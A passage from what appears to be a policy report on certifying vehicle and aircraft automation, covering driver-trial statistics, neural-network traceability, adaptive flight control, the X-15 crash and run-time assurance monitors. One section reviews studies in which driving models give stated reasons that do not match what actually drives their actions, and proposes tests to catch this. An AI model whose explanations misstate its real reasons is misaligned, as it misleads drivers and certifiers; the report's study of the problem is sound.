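Even a large trial provides little evidence about rare events. If the drivers of 100,000 Lindens each take over from Pilot 200 times a year and misread the mode in one takeover in 10,000, there will be 2,000 cases of confusion a year, some at 110 km/h. A trial of 3,000 takeovers, ten by each of 300 people, would have a 74% chance of showing no confusion. To establish a rate below one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 independent takeovers without an error, and ten takeovers by the same person are not independent.

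Only cars in service produce that many takeovers, so approval has to include a plan for collecting data afterwards. The cars' records will contain pedal movements and gaze but not drivers' beliefs, which is the weakness Plum and Shi describe. Asking a sample of owners short questions after unusual takeovers would help to interpret the records.

General knowledge is much cheaper to test on a large scale. Mohammad and colleagues paid respondents £0.70 each for a survey that typically took about three minutes. An applicant could show short films of the Linden to 3,000 people online and save the simulator for errors that arise only while someone is driving.

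### Practice, experts and months of use

Participants learn during a trial. In Gothenburg, all three cases of confusion after a takeover request occurred at the first of the eight requests planned for each participant. The confusion rate was therefore 19% of first requests but only about 2% of all 128 planned requests. An applicant who reports the second figure makes the rate look eight times lower. The main result should be the rate at the first encounter, because every new owner will have a first encounter, perhaps at full speed and with no passenger to explain the system.

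Warnings have a similar effect. George and colleagues told their drivers that the automation might cause collisions, then gave them a silent failure in each of eight automated drives. This design suits a study of how shared control feels, but it cannot show how a driver would respond to the first failure after a year without one.

Experts are poor substitutes for ordinary users for estimating error rates. They know the logic, expect something to happen, and have often practised the response, so their success is weak evidence for a design. Boeing's test pilots, for example, did not face the false warnings that accompanied an MCAS failure in service. TNO warns that an assessor's experience can also distort the result. But the certifier should take an expert's confusion seriously as evidence against the design, because a person with less knowledge is unlikely to do better.

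In the survey by Mohammad and colleagues, people who had owned their cars for longer were more confident about which systems they had, but not more accurate by a statistically significant margin. The survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot show how individuals change. Still, the result casts doubt on the common assumption that owners will come to understand their cars' systems with time. Experience corrects mistakes with visible daily consequences, such as pressing the wrong button, but does little to teach a rule that matters once a year. Hundreds of uneventful trips may also make the driver trust the car more than it deserves.

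The applicant should therefore lend the Linden to some participants for at least three months and then repeat the prediction test with scenarios they have not encountered. It should also report how many dropped out, since the people who disliked or misunderstood the car may be the first to return it.

### Pass marks

Few rules set a numerical threshold for what users must understand. The FAA has none for crew errors, and R171 has none for mode awareness. The European Union requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system is free of "unreasonable safety risks", which leaves the threshold to judgement. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for failures in vehicle electronics, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", as quoted in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018).

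Numerical thresholds exist for related problems. ISO 26262 also sorts hazards by the share of drivers who can avoid harm after a failure, with boundaries at 90% and 99%. A test in which all 20 participants succeed counts as support for the 90% class, although the standard states that this demonstrates only about 85%. Demonstrating 90% would take 29 successes out of 29, and demonstrating 99% would take 299 out of 299. NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines on distraction by built-in screens call for at least 21 of 24 participants to keep their glances within set limits.

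The argument for a numerical threshold is strongest where makers certify their own products. Without one, a company that has spent years on a design decides for itself whether four confused drivers out of 50 are too many. A threshold also lets applicants plan and makes it harder for two authorities to reach opposite conclusions from the same data, as Cessna feared they would under the aviation rule.

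A percentage means little unless the reader knows which scenarios were tested. An applicant can reach 95% by choosing easy ones, and can also train participants for the test. A deeper difficulty, according to the University of York, is that nobody has specified in detail how an automated driving system should behave in all possible conditions. Small trials also give a false impression of precision. If 80% of all drivers would meet a criterion, a design has a 26% chance of passing a test that requires 21 of 24 participants to meet it. If the applicant may run the trial three times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 60%.

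The authority should still require a number, but these objections are good reasons to control how applicants use it. The authority should choose at least some of the scenarios and keep them secret until the trial. The applicant should register every trial in advance and report them all. The limit should apply to the upper bound rather than the observed share, so that a small sample works against the applicant. It should also be stricter for more dangerous mistakes, as in this first proposal for the Linden.

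| Mistake at the first encounter | Highest acceptable upper bound | Participants needed if nobody makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Believes Pilot is driving when it is not | 1% | 299 |
| Expects a pedal to complete a takeover without a grip on the wheel | 5% | 59 |
| Does not know why the Pilot button is unlit | 10% | 29 |

If one participant makes the first mistake, the applicant needs 473 participants to meet the same limit. Testing that many people is expensive, but even 1% of the drivers of 100,000 cars is 1,000 people. Experts would have to judge whether the scenarios are realistic, whether the limits suit the danger, and what to do about a mistake that nobody had thought to put in the table. If any participant makes such a mistake and it could kill someone, the applicant should have to explain it before the authority looks at the percentages.

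## Certifying behaviour learned from data

The prediction test for the Linden needs a correct answer to each question. For conventional software, an engineer can work out the answer from the code. A learned component, such as a neural network, learns its behaviour from examples, and even its makers may have to run it to find out what it does. This undermines the usual way of assuring software, which is to trace each piece of code to a requirement.

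### How tracing works

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers derive software requirements from what the aircraft has to do, refine them until a programmer can work from them, and write the code. ISO 26262 describes a similar process for cars, starting from the hazards that a failure could cause.

Suppose the Linden's maker plans a version of Pilot for town streets, which has to yield to pedestrians. In conventional software, the chain could look like this:

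1. The vehicle requirement is that the car yields to anyone on a crossing or about to step onto it.
2. The software requirement is that if a pedestrian is within 1 metre of the kerb and moving towards the crossing at more than 0.3 m/s, the car brakes to a stop 2 metres before the line.
3. The code is a function of about 20 lines that compares the pedestrian's position and speed with these limits.
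4. The tests use pedestrians 0.9 and 1.1 metres from the kerb, moving at 0.2 and 0.4 m/s.

A reviewer who thinks 1 metre is too little can find the number, ask who chose it and have it changed. Testers can also use the chain to find code that no requirement calls for. They run the tests based on the requirements and record which statements the computer executes. A statement that never runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. But tracing cannot show that a requirement is sensible; MCAS, for example, moved the stabiliser much as Boeing had specified.

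### Where the chain breaks

The 20 lines of code take the pedestrian's position as an input. A neural network supplies it by combining the values in a camera image using perhaps 20 million numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusted the weights until the network's output matched the labels people had given to a large set of pictures. No single weight represents a pedestrian or a kerb, and changing one can affect the output for many pictures. The requirement "detect pedestrians" can therefore be traced only to the network as a whole.

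Measuring which code the tests execute does not help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage of a network. The program that runs the network consists largely of loops that multiply, add and replace negative sums with zero, so one picture of an empty street can execute every statement without testing how the network responds to pedestrians.

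The training data also define part of the requirement. Whether the system treats a child on a scooter as a pedestrian depends on how people labelled such children and how many appeared in the pictures. "About to step onto the crossing" is even harder to label, because two people looking at the same picture may disagree. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify.

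This gap contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The NTSB found that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the tracking history it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing, as Herzberg did. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of the safety driver, who was the human backup, to watch the road while distracted by a phone.

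Uber's system had separate stages that investigators could examine, but some newer designs use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path. These designs may have no separate output for "pedestrian" and no braking rule to review.

### When the requirement is a complete table

Engineers can check a network fully if they already have the right answer for every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses two simplified systems that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. In each, a large table gives the correct advice for every combination of values such as distance, angle and time to the closest approach. The table for the full system is too big for current aircraft computers, so researchers train a network to reproduce it in much less memory.

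Christensen and colleagues compared the network with every entry in the table. Good networks gave the right advice for at least 97% of entries. The entries they got wrong went into a small correction table, which the system consults before the network. Together, the network and correction table were right at every point on the original table's grid, and for one of the two systems they took up almost a thousandth of the original space. The check gives no guarantee between grid points, where real aircraft also fly. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions instead of points, but covered only a limited set of encounters.

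No such table exists for pedestrians. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. Even with a faster computer, somebody would still have to decide the right answer for each picture.

### What this does to prediction

A network can change its driving style without any variable marking the change, as in the earlier example of the gaps it leaves in traffic. The user therefore has no short list of modes to learn, and the designers have nothing obvious to display.

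A network's output can also change sharply after a small change in the input. Take a very simple detector that adds up one million pixel values *xᵢ*, each between 0 and 1 and multiplied by a weight *wᵢ*, and turns the sum into a score:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and *z* is 2 for a picture of a pedestrian, which gives a score of 88%. If every pixel changes by one step on a scale of 256, in whichever direction lowers *z*, then *z* falls by 3.9 and the score drops to 13%, although each change is invisible. If the directions are random, the changes nearly cancel out and *z* typically moves by only 0.004. A detector can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail on a particular pattern.

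Physical patterns that fool a network can be visible to people. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a network trained on road signs misread it as a speed limit sign in about 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car. Any driver would have recognised the stop sign. Glare and shadows also change many pixels together, so certifiers should consider ordinary weather as well as deliberate tampering.

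People judge how hard a situation is by how hard they would find it. A driver who has watched the Linden handle a busy junction in the rain will probably expect it to handle a street that is empty except for one pedestrian. But if that pedestrian is carrying a mattress, and the training pictures included nobody like that, the street may be harder for the network than the junction. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people worked better with an AI system whose errors followed a simple and consistent rule. Designers might therefore be right to give up some performance for a limit that drivers can remember, as the Linden's designers did when they disabled Pilot below 3 °C.

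### What the authorities and standards bodies ask for

EASA began with general guidance in a concept paper on AI. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that cooperate with them or act under their oversight (Level 2). EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a proposed third issue. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and advanced automation with a remote user or no user (Level 3).

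Binding rules are further off. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA plans to link them to the existing rules for each part of aviation in a second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles and leaves the details to individual projects. In one project, the equipment maker Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the FAA on a means of compliance for it. A bad recommendation would do little harm because the pilot decides whether to follow it. This made the project a sensible first case, but a poor guide to certifying a system that brakes for pedestrians.

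SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, are drafting a joint standard called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee still planned to publish it in June 2026, according to its slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The committee's page now lists a target date of 31 December 2026 for the draft (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

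In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends the car standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and it is not legally binding.

| Source | Operating limits | Data | Explanation | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance and proposal | Define the operating domain and show that the tests cover it | Representative, traceable data, with independent sets for training and testing | Reliable and timely information for users, and technical explanations for engineers | A realistic role, with training, alerts and a way to override |
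| FAA roadmap and related meetings | Separate behaviour inside the domain from behaviour outside it | Data that cover all valid inputs | Decisions that people can understand or oversee, but no detailed rule for displays | Designers stay accountable; start with low-risk uses |
| ARP6983/ED-324 draft | Set system requirements for a clearly bounded learned component | Requirements for quality, collection and preparation | Users' needs left to separate work | Human factors outside the first issue |
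| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive AI safety requirements from the vehicle's conditions of use | Manage datasets from specification to maintenance | Mainly an aid to engineers' analysis | Largely left to vehicle-level standards |

The aviation approaches, like the UK's military regulator, MAA (2025), start with models that engineers train before use and then leave unchanged. They also limit how much can depend on the model. Aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B, and the first issue of the joint standard goes no higher than C. A network that could cause a pedestrian's death by failing to detect them would probably rank above that limit. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no comparable limit, so carmakers can use learned components for tasks where aviation does not yet allow them.

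EASA's demand on test coverage may be the hardest in the table to meet. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, note that there is no standard method for showing that coverage is complete. They divide each operating condition into ranges, remove combinations that are impossible or not critical, and require at least one test in each remaining combination. For a collision-avoidance system described by five variables, the removal step cut the number of combinations by about 60%.

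A town crossing needs many more variables. Ten conditions, each divided into ten ranges, give ten billion combinations, which would take 317 years to test at one per second. Even then, one test per combination would be weak evidence. Stefani and colleagues say that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. Their list of conditions might include rain and darkness but omit unusual obstacles, such as a mattress on the road.

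According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a different concern about the joint standard, which is that it concentrates on how engineers develop the model and not enough on the finished product. The FAA wants measured properties of the product, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. This emphasis is better for predictability, because a well-documented process can still produce a network that fails to detect people in wheelchairs. But under the roadmap, applicants are also expected to trace AI decisions to requirements, which they can do only for the component as a whole.

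The missing human factors guidance matters most for mode awareness. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on the subject, also due at the end of 2026. Until authorities adopt such guidance, an applicant could follow the joint standard in full without showing that a pilot can predict how the resulting system will behave. In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

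### A narrower requirement for the network

The Linden's designers can restore part of the chain by keeping the braking rule in conventional code and using the network only to detect pedestrians. They can then set a requirement for the network, for example that in daylight and light rain it must detect at least 99.9% of pedestrians within 40 metres of the car. They can trace that requirement to the network, the training data and a set of test results.

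The tests have to count different pedestrians rather than pictures, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 3,000 in 100 seconds, perhaps all of the same person. The maker also cannot assume that the network will detect a pedestrian in the next picture after missing them in one. An umbrella that hides a face in the first picture probably hides it in the next nine, so ten misses in a row are probably far more likely than the 10⁻²⁰ chance calculated by assuming that the network misses 1% of pictures independently.

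As in the trials with drivers, showing with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 requires testing it on about 3,000 different pedestrians without a miss. Each group that the requirement names separately, such as children or wheelchair users, requires about 3,000 more.

### Whether stated reasons are true

Some recent driving models can generate written explanations of their actions. In October 2025, NVIDIA published Alpamayo-R1, which plans a path and writes a short explanation of why it is about to take an action, such as slowing for a pedestrian. If such explanations were reliable, they could give drivers and investigators much of the information that tracing no longer provides.

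A model may output that it is yielding and then drive on, which a tester can detect by comparing the statement with the path. It may also yield as stated, but for a reason other than the one it gave. NVIDIA reported that further training increased the agreement between Alpamayo-R1's reasoning and its actions by 37%. That addresses the first problem but may not solve the second, because a model can learn to generate a fitting reason for a path it would have chosen anyway.

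Xurui Song and colleagues tested for the second problem in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). They trained driving models to reason in words before planning a path, then removed different parts of the information. The plans became much worse without data on the car's own motion and route, but changed only slightly without the written reasoning. Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning was mostly a by-product. The study used models trained for the experiment and a standard planning test, so a production car could behave differently, but its maker should have to demonstrate the difference.

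Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models that process both pictures and text questions about driving. The models often gave plausible answers even when the pictures were badly degraded or missing, apparently by relying on general knowledge and clues in the question. A certifier who read only the answers might not have noticed that the models lacked a usable image of the road.

For the Linden, testers could take recordings in which the car reports "Slowing for the pedestrian on the right", remove the pedestrian and run the software again. If the car still slows in 30 cases out of 100, the statement was wrong or incomplete in those cases. The model may have learned to slow for the crossing's white stripes, or it may slow for either the stripes or the pedestrian, in which case the statement left out the stripes. To find out which, the testers would also have to remove the stripes and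 leave the pedestrian.

### Whether stated reasons help users

A false reason can be worse than none. If the Linden slows for the stripes but reports that it is slowing for pedestrians, the driver will expect it to yield to pedestrians on a street without stripes.

Telling drivers the true reasons for a car's actions can help them drive safely. In a 2015 simulator study by Jeamin Koo and colleagues, 64 people drove a car that sometimes braked by itself. Those who heard both what the car was doing and why drove most safely, though they liked the messages less than people who heard only why. But the researchers wrote the messages and knew they were true.

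Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing prediction, though they studied general language models rather than cars. They checked whether people could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. The predictions were often wrong, and they were no more accurate when the explanations sounded more plausible. Asking drivers whether they find a car's explanations convincing is therefore a poor test of whether they can predict its behaviour.

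An applicant who wants credit for the reasons a car gives for its actions should run the prediction test with two groups and show only one of them the car's statements from earlier drives. Both groups then predict what the car will do in new scenes, including some in which the stated cause is present but the car does not react. If the group that saw the statements predicts no better than the other, the statements don't make the car more predictable, though they may still reassure drivers.

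Timing also limits how useful a system's explanations are. A driver with two seconds to act cannot read a sentence, think about it and look for a pedestrian. Explanations are more useful after a drive, or to an engineer looking for the cause of a fault. While driving, most people would get more from a plain limit they already knew.

### Whether a good record is enough

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2018 interview with *Wired* that requiring AI systems to explain themselves would be a "complete disaster". He said people cannot explain most of what they do either, so regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform. Driving examiners judge learners in much the same way. If a system clearly injures fewer people, delaying it until somebody can explain it also leads to deaths.

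The evidence for this position has become much stronger. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks for the same cities, a result that could not have come from analysing the software's weights.

Miles driven provide less evidence about rarer events and particular situations. Even 56.7 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below 5.3 per 100 million miles, while the American average is a little over 1. Overall figures can also hide a specific fault, even in a task that is easy for a human driver, such as stopping for a school bus with flashing lights. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software.

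According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Pilots have a practical reason to want systems they can understand. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, cites data on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had no set procedure to follow. They had to work out what the aircraft was doing, and a system's good average record would not have helped.

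How much understanding a certifier should require depends on whether a person has to step in. Suppose two systems each fail to yield at 100 crossings in a million. One fails only at night when the pedestrian has an umbrella, and the other fails without any pattern that a person could notice. A supervising driver can learn to watch for umbrellas with the first system, but with the second the driver has to watch every crossing, which few people will keep doing when the system succeeds 9,999 times out of 10,000.

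The driver is the safeguard in Assist, so the applicant should have to describe the network's known failures in terms a driver can recognise. An applicant that cannot do this should show that drivers catch the failures anyway, or restrict the system to roads where the failures do little harm. In the town version of Pilot, the driver may be reading and cannot correct a missed pedestrian, so most of the evidence about yielding should come from the record. The driver needs to understand only when Pilot is available and when to take over. Engineers still need to find the causes of Pilot's failures, because a record can show that a car misses one pedestrian in 100,000 but not which one it will miss next.

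## Certifying systems that change after approval

A record of how often the Linden misses pedestrians is useful only while the car stays the same, and many control systems change. An adaptive controller adjusts some of its own parameters from moment to moment, for instance to compensate for a damaged wing. A system that learns in service accumulates lasting changes. For example, a car might gradually learn its driver's preferred following distance. In a software update, the maker replaces one fixed version with another. A carmaker that collects recordings from customers, retrains a network at headquarters and sends out the result is issuing an update, even if it advertises the car as one that learns.

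### What the rules allow

| Change | Civil aircraft | Cars under UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| A controller adjusts its own parameters | Not excluded by name, but the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control software by 2024 | No separate rule in R157 or R171, so the authority judges it with the rest of the design |
| A system learns in service | Outside the first guidance, which assumes a fixed model | Hard to reconcile with the maker's duty to assess each change to approved software |
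| The maker issues an update | Permitted, with FAA approval of the design change if it appreciably affects airworthiness | Permitted if the maker has an approved process for managing updates |

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, explains that safety assurance assumes engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. An update fits this assumption because each version is fixed. Gain scheduling, which is common in aircraft, also fits. A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller responds. Engineers store a set of gains for each range of speed, altitude and configuration, and they test every set beforehand, even though the gains change in flight.

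Learning in service is the kind of change that fits certification worst. If 100,000 Lindens each learned from their own drivers, there could soon be 100,000 versions, and a person who borrowed one would encounter behavior it had learned from someone else. In its AI roadmap, the FAA calls for separate assurance methods for systems that keep learning. It warns that these systems may adapt in ways that make them less safe than they originally were, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

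### How an adaptive controller works

Many adaptive controllers compare the aircraft's response with that of a reference model, which describes how the aircraft should respond. The difference is the tracking error, *e*. Suppose a pilot steadily demands a pitch rate of 1 degree per second. In its simplest form, the controller repeatedly corrects its gain *k* in proportion to the error:

new *k* = old *k* + *γe*

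The learning rate *γ* sets the size of each correction. Suppose the aircraft's pitch rate is *bk*, where *b* is the elevator's effectiveness and *k* is the gain, so the error is *e* = 1 − *bk*. In a healthy aircraft, *b* and *k* are both 1, so the error is zero. If damage halves *b*, the error rises to 0.5. With *γ* = 0.5, each correction then removes a quarter of the remaining error. After ten corrections, the error is below 0.03 and the gain has nearly doubled, to 1.94.

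Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − *γb*. A designer might choose *γ* = 1.5 to correct errors even faster on the damaged aircraft, and the error would still shrink on the healthy one. But the elevator becomes more effective at higher speed. If *b* rises to 1.5, the multiplier is −1.25, so each correction reverses the error and makes it a quarter larger. Tests at *b* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 would not have revealed this.

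An adaptive controller's gain also depends on what has happened earlier in the flight. Of two aircraft at the same speed and height, one can have a gain of 1 and the other a gain of 2, so they respond differently to the same gust. If a gain-scheduled controller needs tests at 200 flight conditions, an adaptive one with two gains, each with 100 distinguishable values, has 2 million combinations of flight condition and gains. Testing all of them would still not cover the transitions between them.

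In *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, NASA engineer Nguyen (2018) writes that the standard theory can show that an adaptive controller is stable, but not how close it is to instability. Engineers routinely calculate that margin for conventional controllers. Disturbances can also make an adaptive gain drift upwards without limit while the aircraft seems to fly normally. Designers can bound the gain, but the controller then follows commands less closely.

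### Damage the pilot cannot feel

When a controller successfully adapts to a problem, it removes the signs by which a pilot would notice it. Suppose the elevator can move 20 degrees and a normal manoeuvre needs 8. If damage halves the elevator's effectiveness, the controller uses 16 degrees and the aircraft responds as before. At 40% effectiveness it uses all 20, and the pilot still feels no difference. At 30% the manoeuvre would need almost 27 degrees, so the aircraft achieves only three-quarters of the response the pilot wants, and the pilot learns of the damage when there is no control authority left.

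The rocket-powered X-15 research aircraft provided early evidence of this. Between 1961 and 1967, one of the three X-15s made 65 flights with an adaptive system called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the system automatically compensated for changes in trim, a misaligned engine and differences between the two sides of the aircraft. The pilots generally liked this but were uneasy about losing familiar cues. Pilots noticed only one of the two lasting failures that affected the system's performance in flight. Technicians found eight more component failures on the ground. These had done no harm, partly because the backup channels worked, but another failure on top of a hidden one might have been harmful.

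A certifier should therefore require an adaptive system to display how much control authority it is using, and to alert the crew well before it reaches the limit. In the elevator example, a caution at 15 degrees would come when the elevator had lost just under half its effectiveness. This applies the FAA's "bark before bite" principle to damage as well as ice.

### X-15 flight 3-65

At high altitude, the X-15's tail surfaces had almost no air to act on, so small rockets controlled its attitude. The MH-96 raised its gain almost to the point where the aircraft would oscillate and held it there. It also switched the rockets on when the gain was high, since a high gain normally meant thin air. But electrical noise could resemble an oscillation and drive the gain down, which weakened the controls and could turn the rockets off.

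On 15 November 1967, US Air Force Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 to high altitude with several experiments aboard. One of them, in a wing-tip pod, had a commercial motor that nobody had tested for high altitude. The times below come from Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 60 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor begins to arc and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
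| 81 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 87 | He switches the main attitude display to its precision mode |
| 93–113 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, banks too far, and the nose begins to drift right |
| 141 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft |
| 178 | He takes manual control of the rockets with the left-hand stick |
| 198 | Ground control tells him he is a little high but in "real good shape" |
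| 212 | He reports that the aircraft seems "squirrelly" |
| 234 | He reports a spin |
| 263 | The aircraft comes out of the spin, upside down and diving at 45 degrees |
| 270 | The MH-96 begins driving the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits |
| 287 | The aircraft starts to break up |

Adams was killed, probably after misreading the attitude display. A needle that normally showed yaw error (the nose pointing to one side) showed roll error in precision mode. His use of the left-hand stick suggests that he read it as yaw error, so he would have been making yaw corrections in response to roll error while the nose swung further round. He had selected precision mode himself 91 seconds before he took manual control. The panel had a selector switch and a light for the mode, but NASA (2015) names the lack of a mode indication on the instrument itself as a primary contributing factor. The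 three X-15s also had different instrument panels.

Even so, the aircraft came out of the spin. It then fell into thicker air, where the tail surfaces became powerful again, and the MH-96 went into a violent oscillation. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so when pitch control used all their movement, none was left for roll. On two earlier flights, large commands had masked the small signals that the system used to set its gain, and pilots had briefly lost roll control. In the final dive, the oscillation continued until it broke the aircraft apart.

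Adams was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he moved to the left-hand stick, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. A pilot with failing controls can understandably forget a switch, so a certifier should require the design to deal with this automatically. Switching to fixed gains, which the other two X-15s used, would be better than turning the system off, because NASA gave an X-15 little chance of surviving re-entry without stabilisation.

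The original accident board blamed distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo, though the vertigo remains speculation. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the aircraft's design and on ground control, which failed to warn Adams despite erratic data and his reports of malfunctions. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had ended the mission when they saw these signs.

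In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident and replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller, but the simulation shows only that modern methods can cope with a severe failure of one surface. They represented the electrical fault as an assumed 80% loss of effectiveness on one tail surface and left out both the misread needle and the pilot's recovery from the spin, so the simulation cannot show that a modern controller would have saved Adams.

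### NASA's later flights and certification studies

NASA kept testing adaptive control because it could help a crew land a damaged aircraft. In one of its programmes in the mid-2000s, the pilot and the adaptive system reacted to each other and caused oscillations. NASA then tried a deliberately simple controller on an F/A-18 fighter. Five pilots made ten research flights with three versions of it, as Pavlock, Larson and Less describe in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*. The simplest version adjusted one gain for pitch and one for roll.

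When simulated failures made the aircraft less steady, all three versions of the adaptive controller followed the pilot's commands more closely than a non-adaptive controller. The most complex version received the best ratings, though in some of these tests flying with it still took more work than flying the undamaged aircraft. The pilots also felt small, unwanted pitch movements while getting into position for a test. The simulator sessions had often skipped this step, so nobody had looked for a problem there.

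The research computer had an armed state, in which it calculated commands while the standard computer flew the aircraft, and an engaged state, in which it took control. It disengaged automatically if the aircraft left a safe range of speed and height. In 2013, the same aircraft flew over 100 test trajectories for the Space Launch System, NASA's large rocket. The rocket's control design keeps a fixed controller and strengthens or weakens its response only when tracking is poor or an unwanted oscillation appears, which makes it easier to analyse than a controller that can learn any gain.

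In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) reviewed 25 items that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, calls for and found six harder to provide for an adaptive system, including the requirements, the test cases and the verification plan. Some developers replied that they could produce every document with existing methods. Jacklin agreed, but pointed out that without an earlier approval to compare against, neither they nor the FAA could tell whether the documents were good enough.

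An applicant has to start with a testable requirement, such as "After a sudden loss of up to half the elevator's effectiveness, the pitch error falls below 10% within two seconds, from any permitted gain and at any permitted speed." A certifier can check this requirement, although it excludes worse damage, when a crew would most want help. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise found that they could work out which software objectives apply to one specific adaptive system, but could hardly do so for adaptive systems in general.

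### Run-time assurance

If engineers cannot verify a controller in advance, they can limit what it can do. In run-time assurance, a simpler, verified monitor checks the complex controller's behavior and switches to a safe backup when the system nears a limit. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out an architecture for this as an alternative to assuring the complex function during design. The 2017 edition covered only drones. The standard is voluntary, so an applicant still needs the authority's agreement to use it.

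Suppose a neural network steers the Linden in Pilot:

1. The network, as the complex controller, proposes a steering command.
2. The monitor, a short conventional program, measures the distance to the lane marking and the car's sideways speed.
3. It compares the distance with the switching condition, which is the room the backup would need to keep the car in its lane.
4. If there is only just enough room, the monitor blocks the network's command and the backup steers the car towards the middle of the lane.

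If the car drifts sideways at speed *v*, the switch takes time *t*, and the backup can slow the drift at rate *a*, the room it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

With *t* = 0.3 seconds and *a* = 1 m/s², a drift of 0.5 m/s needs 28 cm, and a drift of 1 m/s needs 80 cm, which is all the space on either side of a 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane. The monitor must therefore also limit the sideways speed, or the switch may come too late.

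The monitor does not react to anything the network does within these limits, so the car could drift at up to 0.5 m/s, as far as half a metre to either side of the centre. It would stay in its lane, but neither its driver nor a motorcyclist alongside could predict its path. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says that the learned component "may still contain surprises", but that the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. The architecture can do this only for the dangers that the monitor checks. In Assist, a sudden half-metre swerve could make the driver wrench the wheel, and no check on the network's commands would prevent the driver's reaction.

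The backup also has to suit the vehicle's condition. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes a version in which a certified controller takes over whenever an untrusted one reaches a boundary. In a damaged aircraft, the certified controller may no longer work and the adaptive one may be the crew's best hope, so the boundary has to be removed. Rushby considers an automatic switch for removing it impossible to certify and doubts that pilots would ever use a manual one.

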